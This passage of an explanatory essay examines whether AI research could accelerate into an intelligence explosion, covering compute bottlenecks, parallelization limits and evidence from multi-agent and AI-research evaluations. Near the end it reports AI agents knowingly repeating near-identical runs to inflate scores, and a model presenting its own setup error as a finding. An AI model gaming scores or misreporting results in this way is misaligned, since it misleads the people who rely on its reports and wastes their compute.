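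AI research may also offer more ways around a shortage than manufacturing does. A washing-machine factory, for example, has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. An AI company could also extrapolate from small tests, improve its scaffolding or generate better data, and only one of these routes needs to work.

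Davidson's final argument, which does most to determine his range for ρ, is a judgement about the disputed cap itself. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

He concludes that compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion, because values of ρ within his range give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The difference appears to matter sooner in the table, where 900 times the labour makes progress 30 times as fast at a ρ of 0 and 10 times as fast at −0.2.

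Even so, the two sides make similar forecasts. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five OOMs in less than a year despite bottlenecks. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about 15% for five OOMs of software progress in a year.

### What counts as an experiment

A sceptic can accept that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs and still argue that only large experiments are informative. Suppose a useful experiment needs at least 1% of the compute used in an AI company's largest training run. If the company's hardware and the compute used in that run stay the same, more efficient algorithms won't increase the number of useful experiments it can run.

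Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has probably fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet software progress did not slow. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to identify ideas that work at scale. That explains how progress continued, but it also supports Davidson's view that researchers can learn a lot without full-size experiments.

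Greenblatt raised a different problem in the comments on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The CES function treats its two inputs alike, so if fixed compute limits the gain from labour, fixed labour must also limit the gain from compute. Since 2012, experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and human labour by only three or four. If ρ were strongly negative, labour should by now be the bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share is growing.

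Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low ρ when the input is raw compute. He thought it was much weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed little while useful labour has grown perhaps tenfold, after adjusting for duplicated work and lower average quality. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold change would have made experiments scarcer relative to labour, but extra researchers would still have helped, which is roughly what companies report.

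### Copies, speed and taste under a cap

More copies and faster thinking both increase labour (L), so neither can raise progress above the cap. Speed's advantage over numbers therefore matters little once labour is abundant.

The effect of research taste depends on whether the formula treats it as labour or as compute. If a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones, taste adds labour and leaves the cap unchanged. If better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment, it works like extra compute, and doubling the amount learned from each experiment doubles the cap. For a company with 900 times its original labour and a ρ of −0.4, doubling labour again would raise the pace by 4%, while doubling the amount learned from each experiment would raise it by 90%.

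The second treatment seems closer to what researchers mean by taste, and some early evidence supports it. *TasteVal* (2026) measures the research taste of AI systems as a compute multiplier. Across four settings, Claude Opus 5 achieved a higher multiplier when it used more tokens to think about the research. Extra labour may therefore raise the cap indirectly, by allowing more thought about which experiments to run and what their results mean. This works only while more thought keeps improving the choices.

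A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that taste goes out of date without new experimental results, an objection a reader had also made to the AI Futures Model. Davidson replied that AI systems could learn from far more results than any person. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance the field by one step, a human expert might see ten of them up close, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. The commenter agreed in part but noted that people in the same company also learn from each other's experiments.

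Davidson's reply is convincing for the first improvement in taste, which comes from giving AI a hundredfold advantage in experience without any new chips. But a company can make that gain only once. When its AI already learns from every result, further improvement has to come from running more experiments or learning more from each one.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how strongly compute per employee responded to relative prices.

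| Input besides labour | Estimated σ | Standard error | What it implies for unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | No cap |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | No gain at all |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

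The answer depends on whether compute is measured in raw computation or in near-frontier experiments. The price of a given amount of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labour. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into compute, which suggests that labour is not a good replacement for experiments.

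Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which largely explains why the regression fits the data so closely. The result could be badly distorted if the true ratio changed over time, though a constant error would not matter. The one-third figure is itself in doubt, since Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

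The first estimate varies too, falling to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. A σ of 0.89 is below the threshold, but with equal weights it would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times.

Past software progress is also hard to explain if σ is zero. If the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow and labour could not replace them, progress should have stalled unless larger training runs were themselves producing the gains, as Ho suspects.

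Newer work has not settled the question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and gets an explosion in 49% of simulations. But this σ describes how well research tasks can replace each other, including tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute.

Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on labour and experiment compute inconclusive. To avoid choosing a value for σ, they estimate how much research effort must rise with AI capability for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate is at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by 16 points, which is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues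 consider even that too high. If labour's share is a half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research input, an increase of a little over 4% a point.

### A threefold cut in returns

Experiment compute can prevent acceleration even if there is no cap. Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at frontier AI companies. A company that spends efficiently should get about two thirds of its progress from compute and one third from labour. If compute stops growing and ρ is 0, only the contribution from labour remains, so r falls to a third of its original value. This lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.9 to roughly 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to roughly 0.4 for image recognition.

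Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller reduction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. A threefold cut would lower the 4 to 1.33. They then multiply by 9/16 to account for fixed hardware scale and subtract 0.5 to account for returns that worsen before ASARA arrives. Applied to 1.33, these steps would give 0.75 and then a starting r of 0.25, instead of their 1.2.

How much to reduce r again depends on what counts as an experiment. If the measure is raw compute, its rapid growth produced much of the past progress, so r needs a large cut. If only near-frontier experiments count, as Davidson and Houlden think likely, r needs little adjustment because their number hardly grew. A sceptic therefore can't combine the low σ from counting near-frontier experiments with the full threefold cut from counting raw compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also expects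 r to be lower when compute is fixed or grows slowly, and it cautions that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned trials of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues note that such trials would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of extra people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

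Asking managers about the effect of doubling labour or compute could reveal the weights of the two inputs, but it would be a poor way to measure ρ. With equal weights, twice the labour raises the pace of research by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No survey of managers could detect that difference. With thirty times the labour, the pace rises 5.5-fold if ρ is 0 and 3.2-fold if ρ is −0.4, a difference that a trial might detect. AI labour makes such a trial possible, though the result would also depend on how good the AI is at research. Asking about large cuts in compute also helps, as in the informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland used, but the answers are still guesses.

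Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, a company could replace large experiments with many small ones, and the number of near-frontier experiments would be the wrong input to count. But the final comparison needs a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

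## Trammell's model: a moving limit on how many researchers are useful

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments might not be able to use an unlimited number of researchers, though the growth law implies that it could. With λ at 0.6, 100,000 times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, so a year of ordinary progress takes about nine hours. With ten billion times as many, it takes about half a minute.

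Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose engineers are trying to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test a possible improvement, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, adding engineers can't eliminate the time these rounds take.

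In production, a firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery, because anyone can use an idea once it exists. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

### Parallelization technology

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, including tools for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. The factory simulator is one example. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more compute at once. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits useful research input: the raw input itself, or the technology for using it in parallel. Adding this rule to the growth law gives:

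dS/dt = θ × min(E, P)^λ × S^(1−β)

Here P is the largest workforce that can do useful work with current tools. As long as E is smaller than P, the limit has no effect. Once E is larger, adding researchers doesn't help until P rises.

P depends on tools and methods, so it can rise without new chips, whereas the cap in the CES formula depends on the supply of experiment compute. If that supply is fixed and labour is abundant, the cap has the same effect as a P that never rises.

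Trammell thinks that parallelization technology usually improved fast enough in the past that a lack of researchers limited progress more than the limit on how many could be useful. If he is right, historical data can't show what the limit on useful researchers is, or whether it rose with the workforce or was always far above it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. ASARA's 30 copies per human researcher would be like three to five years of that growth at once.

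### When progress still accelerates

Suppose again that AI does all the research, so that E = kS, and that P grows as a power q of software. If q is 1, doubling software also doubles the number of researchers the company can use. If q is 0.5, software has to improve fourfold to do the same. Once the limit applies:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λq−β)

Trammell's essay describes three cases in words. In this notation, and assuming that r is above 1, they are:

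| How fast parallelization technology improves | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | q ≥ 1 | The usual explosion |
| More slowly than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | 1/r < q < 1 | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | q = 1/r | Possibly faster growth than before automation, but no indefinite acceleration |

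If q is below 1/r, progress eventually slows. The threshold is 1/r because the effort needed to keep software growing at a steady rate rises as S^(β/λ), which equals S^(1/r). Equivalently, a q below 1 multiplies r by q, and progress keeps accelerating only if qr is above 1.

Historical estimates of r are therefore still useful, because an r below 1 rules out a software explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model too. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on q. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, q has to be above 0.83, so parallelization technology must almost keep up with the workforce. With an r of 3.6, the top of their range, a q of 0.28 is enough.

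Tadepalli's model also has a moving limit, but it comes from tasks that only people can do. As AI learns to do more of these tasks, the limit on total research rises. Progress accelerates only if AI labour and the limit both grow fast enough, so whether it accelerates depends on the smaller of their two returns. The central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for AI labour and 3.45 for the limit, and labour is the slower of the two in 80% of simulations. These figures can't be used as estimates of q, because they don't measure coordination or serial time, but they show that a limit can rise too fast to constrain research.

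### An illustration with three values of q

The numbers in this example are invented. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so r is 2 and the threshold for q is 0.5. Software initially improves at a rate that would double it in a month, and the company starts with exactly as many researchers as it can use. The example leaves out experiment compute and any limit on how much software can improve.

| q | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to a 32-fold improvement | Months to 1,000-fold | Months to a million-fold | Share of the workforce that is useful at 1,000-fold |
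|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high) | 0.81 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 100% |
| 0.75 (middle) | 0.90 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 18% |
| 0.5 (low) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3% |

With the high value, software reaches a 32-fold improvement only two months sooner than with the low value, but it reaches a million-fold improvement more than 15 months sooner. If the equation held forever, software would become infinitely good after 4.8 months with the high value and after 9.6 months with the middle one. With the low value, it would keep doubling once a month.

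These results are sensitive to r. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.3, r falls to 1.2, and the middle value of q no longer gives an explosion. Each doubling then takes about 3.5% longer than the last.

### Serial depth in experiments

One source of the limit is what Trammell calls serial depth, which means that some computations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology to shorten each one. Trammell's example is faster chips, which a company in a purely software-driven explosion wouldn't have.

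Trammell shows that a company can't, in general, avoid waiting for experiments by getting enough chips to run every possible one at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres on each side.

A milder version of the same problem affects ordinary research. In the six-experiment project, each result points to one of three possible follow-ups, so preparing for every outcome takes 364 experiments. With one researcher for each experiment and unlimited chips, the company could run all six rounds at once and finish six times as fast. Each further round would require about three times as many researchers.

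| Researchers | Speed-up on a chain of experiments | Speed-up if λ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 364 | 6 | 34 |
| 29,524 | 10 | 480 |
| 797,161 | 13 | 3,500 |

The two calculations nearly agree for a team of four but differ by a factor of more than 250 for a team of 800,000. A constant λ could therefore fit data from small teams well and still predict the output of a huge automated workforce very poorly. The limit is tighter in this example than in real research, though, because the example covers a single project, and a company with many independent projects could use far more people.

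In the chain of experiments, speed grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) tries a logarithmic rule for technological progress in the whole economy. Under this rule, ten million times as much research effort raises annual productivity growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6%, even if ideas don't get harder to find. With the paper's usual constant λ of 0.75, the same effort would at first make progress almost 180,000 times as fast.

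In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes a related argument about generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless generation time rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each loop takes a week, and software improves twofold in the first week, fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third, progress accelerates every week but software never becomes infinitely good.

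On the fastest path in the illustration, the twentieth doubling takes about half a day. In that time, the company would have to find, test and deploy the improvements and do any retraining they require. Serial depth probably makes the last part of that path impossible, but it hinders the first few doublings much less, since they take weeks.

### Coordinating a million copies

The limit also comes from the difficulty of coordinating so many researchers. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results, spread themselves across promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell argues that only a finite number can do this usefully at any moment. Raising that number is also a research problem, with the same constraints as any other.

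If each of a million copies writes a 500-word summary of its day's work, they produce 500 million words a day. At 500 words a second, a copy would need more than 11 days to read them all. Models can read faster than they write, but the company would still need a good system for deciding what each copy should know.

AI copies would have large advantages over a human staff of the same size. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, whereas a new employee needs years of education and then time to learn the job. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and other results in a form they can all use immediately. He expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. Further gains would then depend, as before, on better parallelization technology.

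The size of this jump may matter as much as q. Suppose the company in the illustration can at first use 100 times as many researchers as it has. With q at 0.5, progress follows the fastest path until software has improved 10,000-fold, which takes about four and a half months. Progress then stops accelerating, but by that time software is doubling every two days, so this case would look very much like an explosion even though the acceleration doesn't continue indefinitely. Even with q at 0.25, software would improve about 460-fold in four months before progress began to slow.

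Cunningham and colleagues, including Trammell, call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than others. For instance, if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, cutting one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

One reader of Trammell's essay expected better AI designs to eventually remove most of the coordination problem, because such systems would keep learning as they worked and would exchange their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. Serial depth would then be the main constraint. The futurist Naam (2026), however, doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large swarms of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

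### Gains that don't depend on numbers

Trammell himself lists several ways in which automation could speed up research without simply adding researchers:

- **Ability.** Each copy could become more intelligent, or develop better research taste, much faster than a person can.
- **Loyalty.** AI models presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor. Some models of economic growth suggest that this would help technological progress enormously.
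- **Diversity.** Designers can change neural networks far more easily than human brains, so a team of AI systems could eventually have a wider range of approaches than a human team of the same size.

Loyalty is probably the least important of these in an explosion that lasts only months, because few employees would have time to leave and build a rival. Trammell says that copies of current models still lack diversity, and that their shared biases severely limit them. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same concern when they reduced their multiplier for a workforce of similar copies. If developers can make copies more diverse, they would raise the limit on how many are useful, because copies with different approaches are less likely to repeat each other's work.

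Trammell's limit is difficult to combine with Davidson and Houlden's model, which counts a more capable researcher as several ordinary ones. That equivalence fails when only a limited number of researchers are useful, because a company that already has as many as it can coordinate gains nothing from doubling their number but can still gain from making each of them better.

The limit is less restrictive when only part of a gain in effective compute goes into extra copies. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold gain brings only three times as many copies, with most of the rest going into ability. The number of copies then grows as effective compute to the power 0.48, and parallelization technology would need to improve only that fast to keep every copy useful. That is about half as fast as it would need to improve if the company took the whole gain as extra copies.

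A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, since ten copies at 100 times human speed need far less coordination than 1,000 at human speed. Running copies faster helps little with serial depth, but better taste does help, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds to reach the same result.

### Testing where the limit lies

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better scaffolding and coordination tools would show how far that limit can move.

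Suppose the test uses 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. If λ is 0.6 and there is no limit in this range, each tenfold increase makes progress about four times as fast. But if current tools can coordinate only 100 agents, a group of 1,000 does no better than a group of 100. Repeating the test with later models could give a rough value for q. For example, if software had improved tenfold and the number of useful agents had risen from 100 to 300, q would be about 0.48.

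The test has to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A large group uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it spends more of the fixed period on hard ones, which could look like poor coordination. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same training efficiency would reduce this problem.

NanoGPT is a practical choice because agents can already improve it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human baseline. METR (2026) also used the problem to compare agents with people, but varied the amount spent rather than the number of agents working at once.

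The small scale is also a drawback. Prime Intellect's runs averaged about 1.4 chip-hours each, whereas a frontier training run takes months on a huge number of chips. Choosing a direction is also easier when everyone has the same measurable goal. A NanoGPT test would therefore provide more evidence about coordination than about serial depth, and might make even coordination look easier than it is in open-ended research.

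Trammell's technical paper suggests another test using the contest's past records. If two improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time, but if one is useful only in combination with the other, they probably had to come in sequence. If many past improvements depended on each other in this way, extra researchers could not have sped up progress much.

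In a history of the contest, METR (2026) sorted the records by how much expertise they required and where the ideas came from. Some entries only switched to a newer software library, while others introduced a new method, such as the Muon optimizer, which changes how the model learns from its errors. But this sorting doesn't show whether an improvement depends on earlier ones, since a difficult invention may work without them and a simple change may need several. To find out, someone would have to remove improvements one at a time and in combination, then retrain the model to see how much of the gain remained.

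## What measurements of AI research work show about the three factors

Trammell's proposed test would assign increasingly large groups of AI agents to one research problem. The closest published experiments vary the number of agents on much simpler tasks, such as exam questions. Their results depend on whether the agents make repeated attempts or divide the work. In repeated attempts, every agent works on the whole problem and the developer keeps one answer, such as the most common one. In divided work, each agent does part of the problem, and the parts then have to fit together.

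### Repeated attempts

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models. They estimated how many independent agents would give answers as varied as each team's. On free-form maths problems, 30 agents that each rechecked their own work gave answers as varied as those of about six independent agents. When the agents also read each other's answers, their answers converged and the figure fell to 1.8. On hard multiple-choice questions, the figure for 30 debating agents was only about 1.2.

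This is the closest thing to a measurement of λ. A sixfold gain from 30 agents implies a λ of about 0.53, close to Davidson and Houlden's 0.6. But the fitted curve flattens as teams grow. If the curve still applied at 900 agents, they would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones, so the increase from 30 to 900 would have a λ of only about 0.3.

The measure is a poor guide to research, though, because it counts varied wrong answers as well as right ones. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how independently the agents were right or wrong, the benefit of extra agents levelled off under every condition. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised this limit.

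*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) also found that mixed teams did better. It compared teams of 2 to 16 agents with the total number of model calls fixed, and found that adding copies of a single model brought diminishing returns. Both results support Kokotajlo and Lifland's decision to penalise a workforce of near-identical copies, but don't show how large the penalty should be.

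Agents that talk to each other also have to process each other's messages. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell as teams grew, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Going from one copy of Llama 3.1 70B to eight cut accuracy on abstract algebra and formal logic by about 27%. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams a memory of earlier tasks, and larger teams generally did better. But a team of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 overtook a team of seven after about five tasks.

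### Divided work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every team had the same total compute as the single agent.

| Task | Team's result relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a coordinating agent | 81% better |
| Web browsing, with agents exchanging findings directly | 9% better |
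| Planning in a game, with any team structure | 39% to 70% worse |

Agents can analyse parts of the financial task separately, whereas each step of a plan has to fit the steps before it. Teams amplified errors 17-fold when their agents worked separately, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

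These results don't give an estimate of λ, because adding agents left less compute for each one.

Some research can be divided almost perfectly among AI copies. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied the same AI workflow to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices and developed a new extension for 923. The workflow can process each article independently, so twice as many copies should finish in about half the time, which means a λ close to 1. An AI company has some work like this, such as checking old experiments for bugs, but its main task is to improve one system whose parts affect each other.

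The largest attempt at a research community of agents is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created.

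The extra agents were useful for checking results. Agents recomputed the main findings from saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. They also wrote scripts to test 276 referee criticisms on the original data. About half of the major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion.

But the agents seldom built on each other's discoveries, and their citation chains were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Many ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. The community therefore produced many parallel studies but showed little sign of the long sequences of dependent results that a software intelligence explosion would need.

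These studies don't establish a value of λ for AI research, but they suggest that using a single value is too simple, since λ seems to be close to 1 for separate checks and close to 0 for a debate over one answer. An automated company could shift work towards tasks that divide well, but only until the other tasks became the bottleneck.

### Faster coding and slower releases

Software development provides the best data on what happens when one stage of a project speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk of undetected AI use in the comparison group.

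The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The effects of using all three were:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
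| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the people who still review changes and manage releases. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use during an app's first three months.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the CES formula, far below the values in dispute for experiment compute. With equal weights, even unlimited AI output would make a stage only 1.26 times as productive.

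This number describes a process in which people still have to approve what AI produces. It should not be used for a fully automated company, which would not have that bottleneck. It is more relevant to the period before full automation, when AI may write nearly all the code while people still decide what to test and whether to believe the result.

The study doesn't isolate serial speed either, because a developer can produce more commits by finishing each task sooner or by running several agents at once. Releases are an imperfect measure of progress, because a team may put more improvements into each one. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

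A randomised trial by METR (2025) measured task-completion speed more directly, by having experienced open-source developers work on their own projects with and without the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to be careful with the surveys that many takeoff models use.

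Fast agents shorten work that involves little waiting. Human peer review often takes months. In the society of AI scientists, an agent that edited a journal read the code of three submissions within 15 minutes and found that in each one the code did not match the claim. Within 100 seconds of the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found leaked test answers and withdrew the study.

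AI can sometimes also shorten the wait for calculations to run. In 496 articles, about 11% of the total, Schwartz and colleagues' workflow made a calculation run more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Frontier training code probably has much less waste to remove than an economist's scripts, but such gains would help most when thinking is already fast.

### Choosing and judging experiments

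Evidence about research taste used to be mainly opinion, such as the AI Futures Project's survey of 12 people. In several newer studies, AI systems choose a direction, run the experiments and report the results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model after its main training run. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

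Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. Owen and Bye corrected for this and credited it with 15% of the gain. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. For a company with limited compute, this wastes experiments and misleads anyone who reads the results.

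A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, but neither matched its result. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried this too but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Such tests can't easily separate research taste from the skill to carry out an idea, because a good idea implemented badly looks like a bad idea.

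InnovationEval covers only one discovery, and Epoch AI chose it from the published successes of human research. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to find something as good. The test shows that these agents could not match one successful team, but it doesn't show how they rank among human researchers.

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception. The best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

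The two results probably differ mostly because the tasks differed. Each of Chen and colleagues' training runs took about 30 minutes on one chip, and benchmarks already existed for every unwanted behaviour, so an agent could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. The comparison also favoured the agents somewhat, because it was between their best methods and those of people who had at most one working day.

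Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the best models met 65% of the standard for human employees. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

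The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

In October, Astra mistook a setup error for a discovery, which is a failure in the part of research taste that involves learning from results. Poor judgement also makes copies less useful. A company with a million AI researchers would need AI to choose which of their ideas to test, and generating more ideas helps much less if the AI judges can't tell good work from bad. In the society of AI scientists, AI referees that read only the text of a study caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

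The society's agents also produced few new ideas. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how models learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 papers from leading conferences.

| Share of papers | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

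The human papers had passed a selective review that rewards novelty, while the agents worked in a community that gave negative results equal credit. Some of the gap must come from this difference. In a separate comparison with ordinary preprints on matched subjects, two AI judges scored the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. This second gap is small, but AI models of this kind are unreliable at recognising good research.

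### Why theorems are different

AI's record in mathematics looks very different. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier that year, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

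Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so the results are strong evidence that AI can find ideas that the best people missed. This makes it much less plausible that AI ability is capped near the human level. But these mathematical problems lack several of the difficulties that make research taste valuable at an AI company.

A proof checker can reject a bad answer using little compute. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a reliable checker can find it without anyone knowing beforehand which attempt to trust. If testing each idea instead requires a large training run, and the company has enough compute for only ten, the chance falls to 1%. To get back to 63%, its researchers would have to choose ideas that succeed about a hundred times as often.

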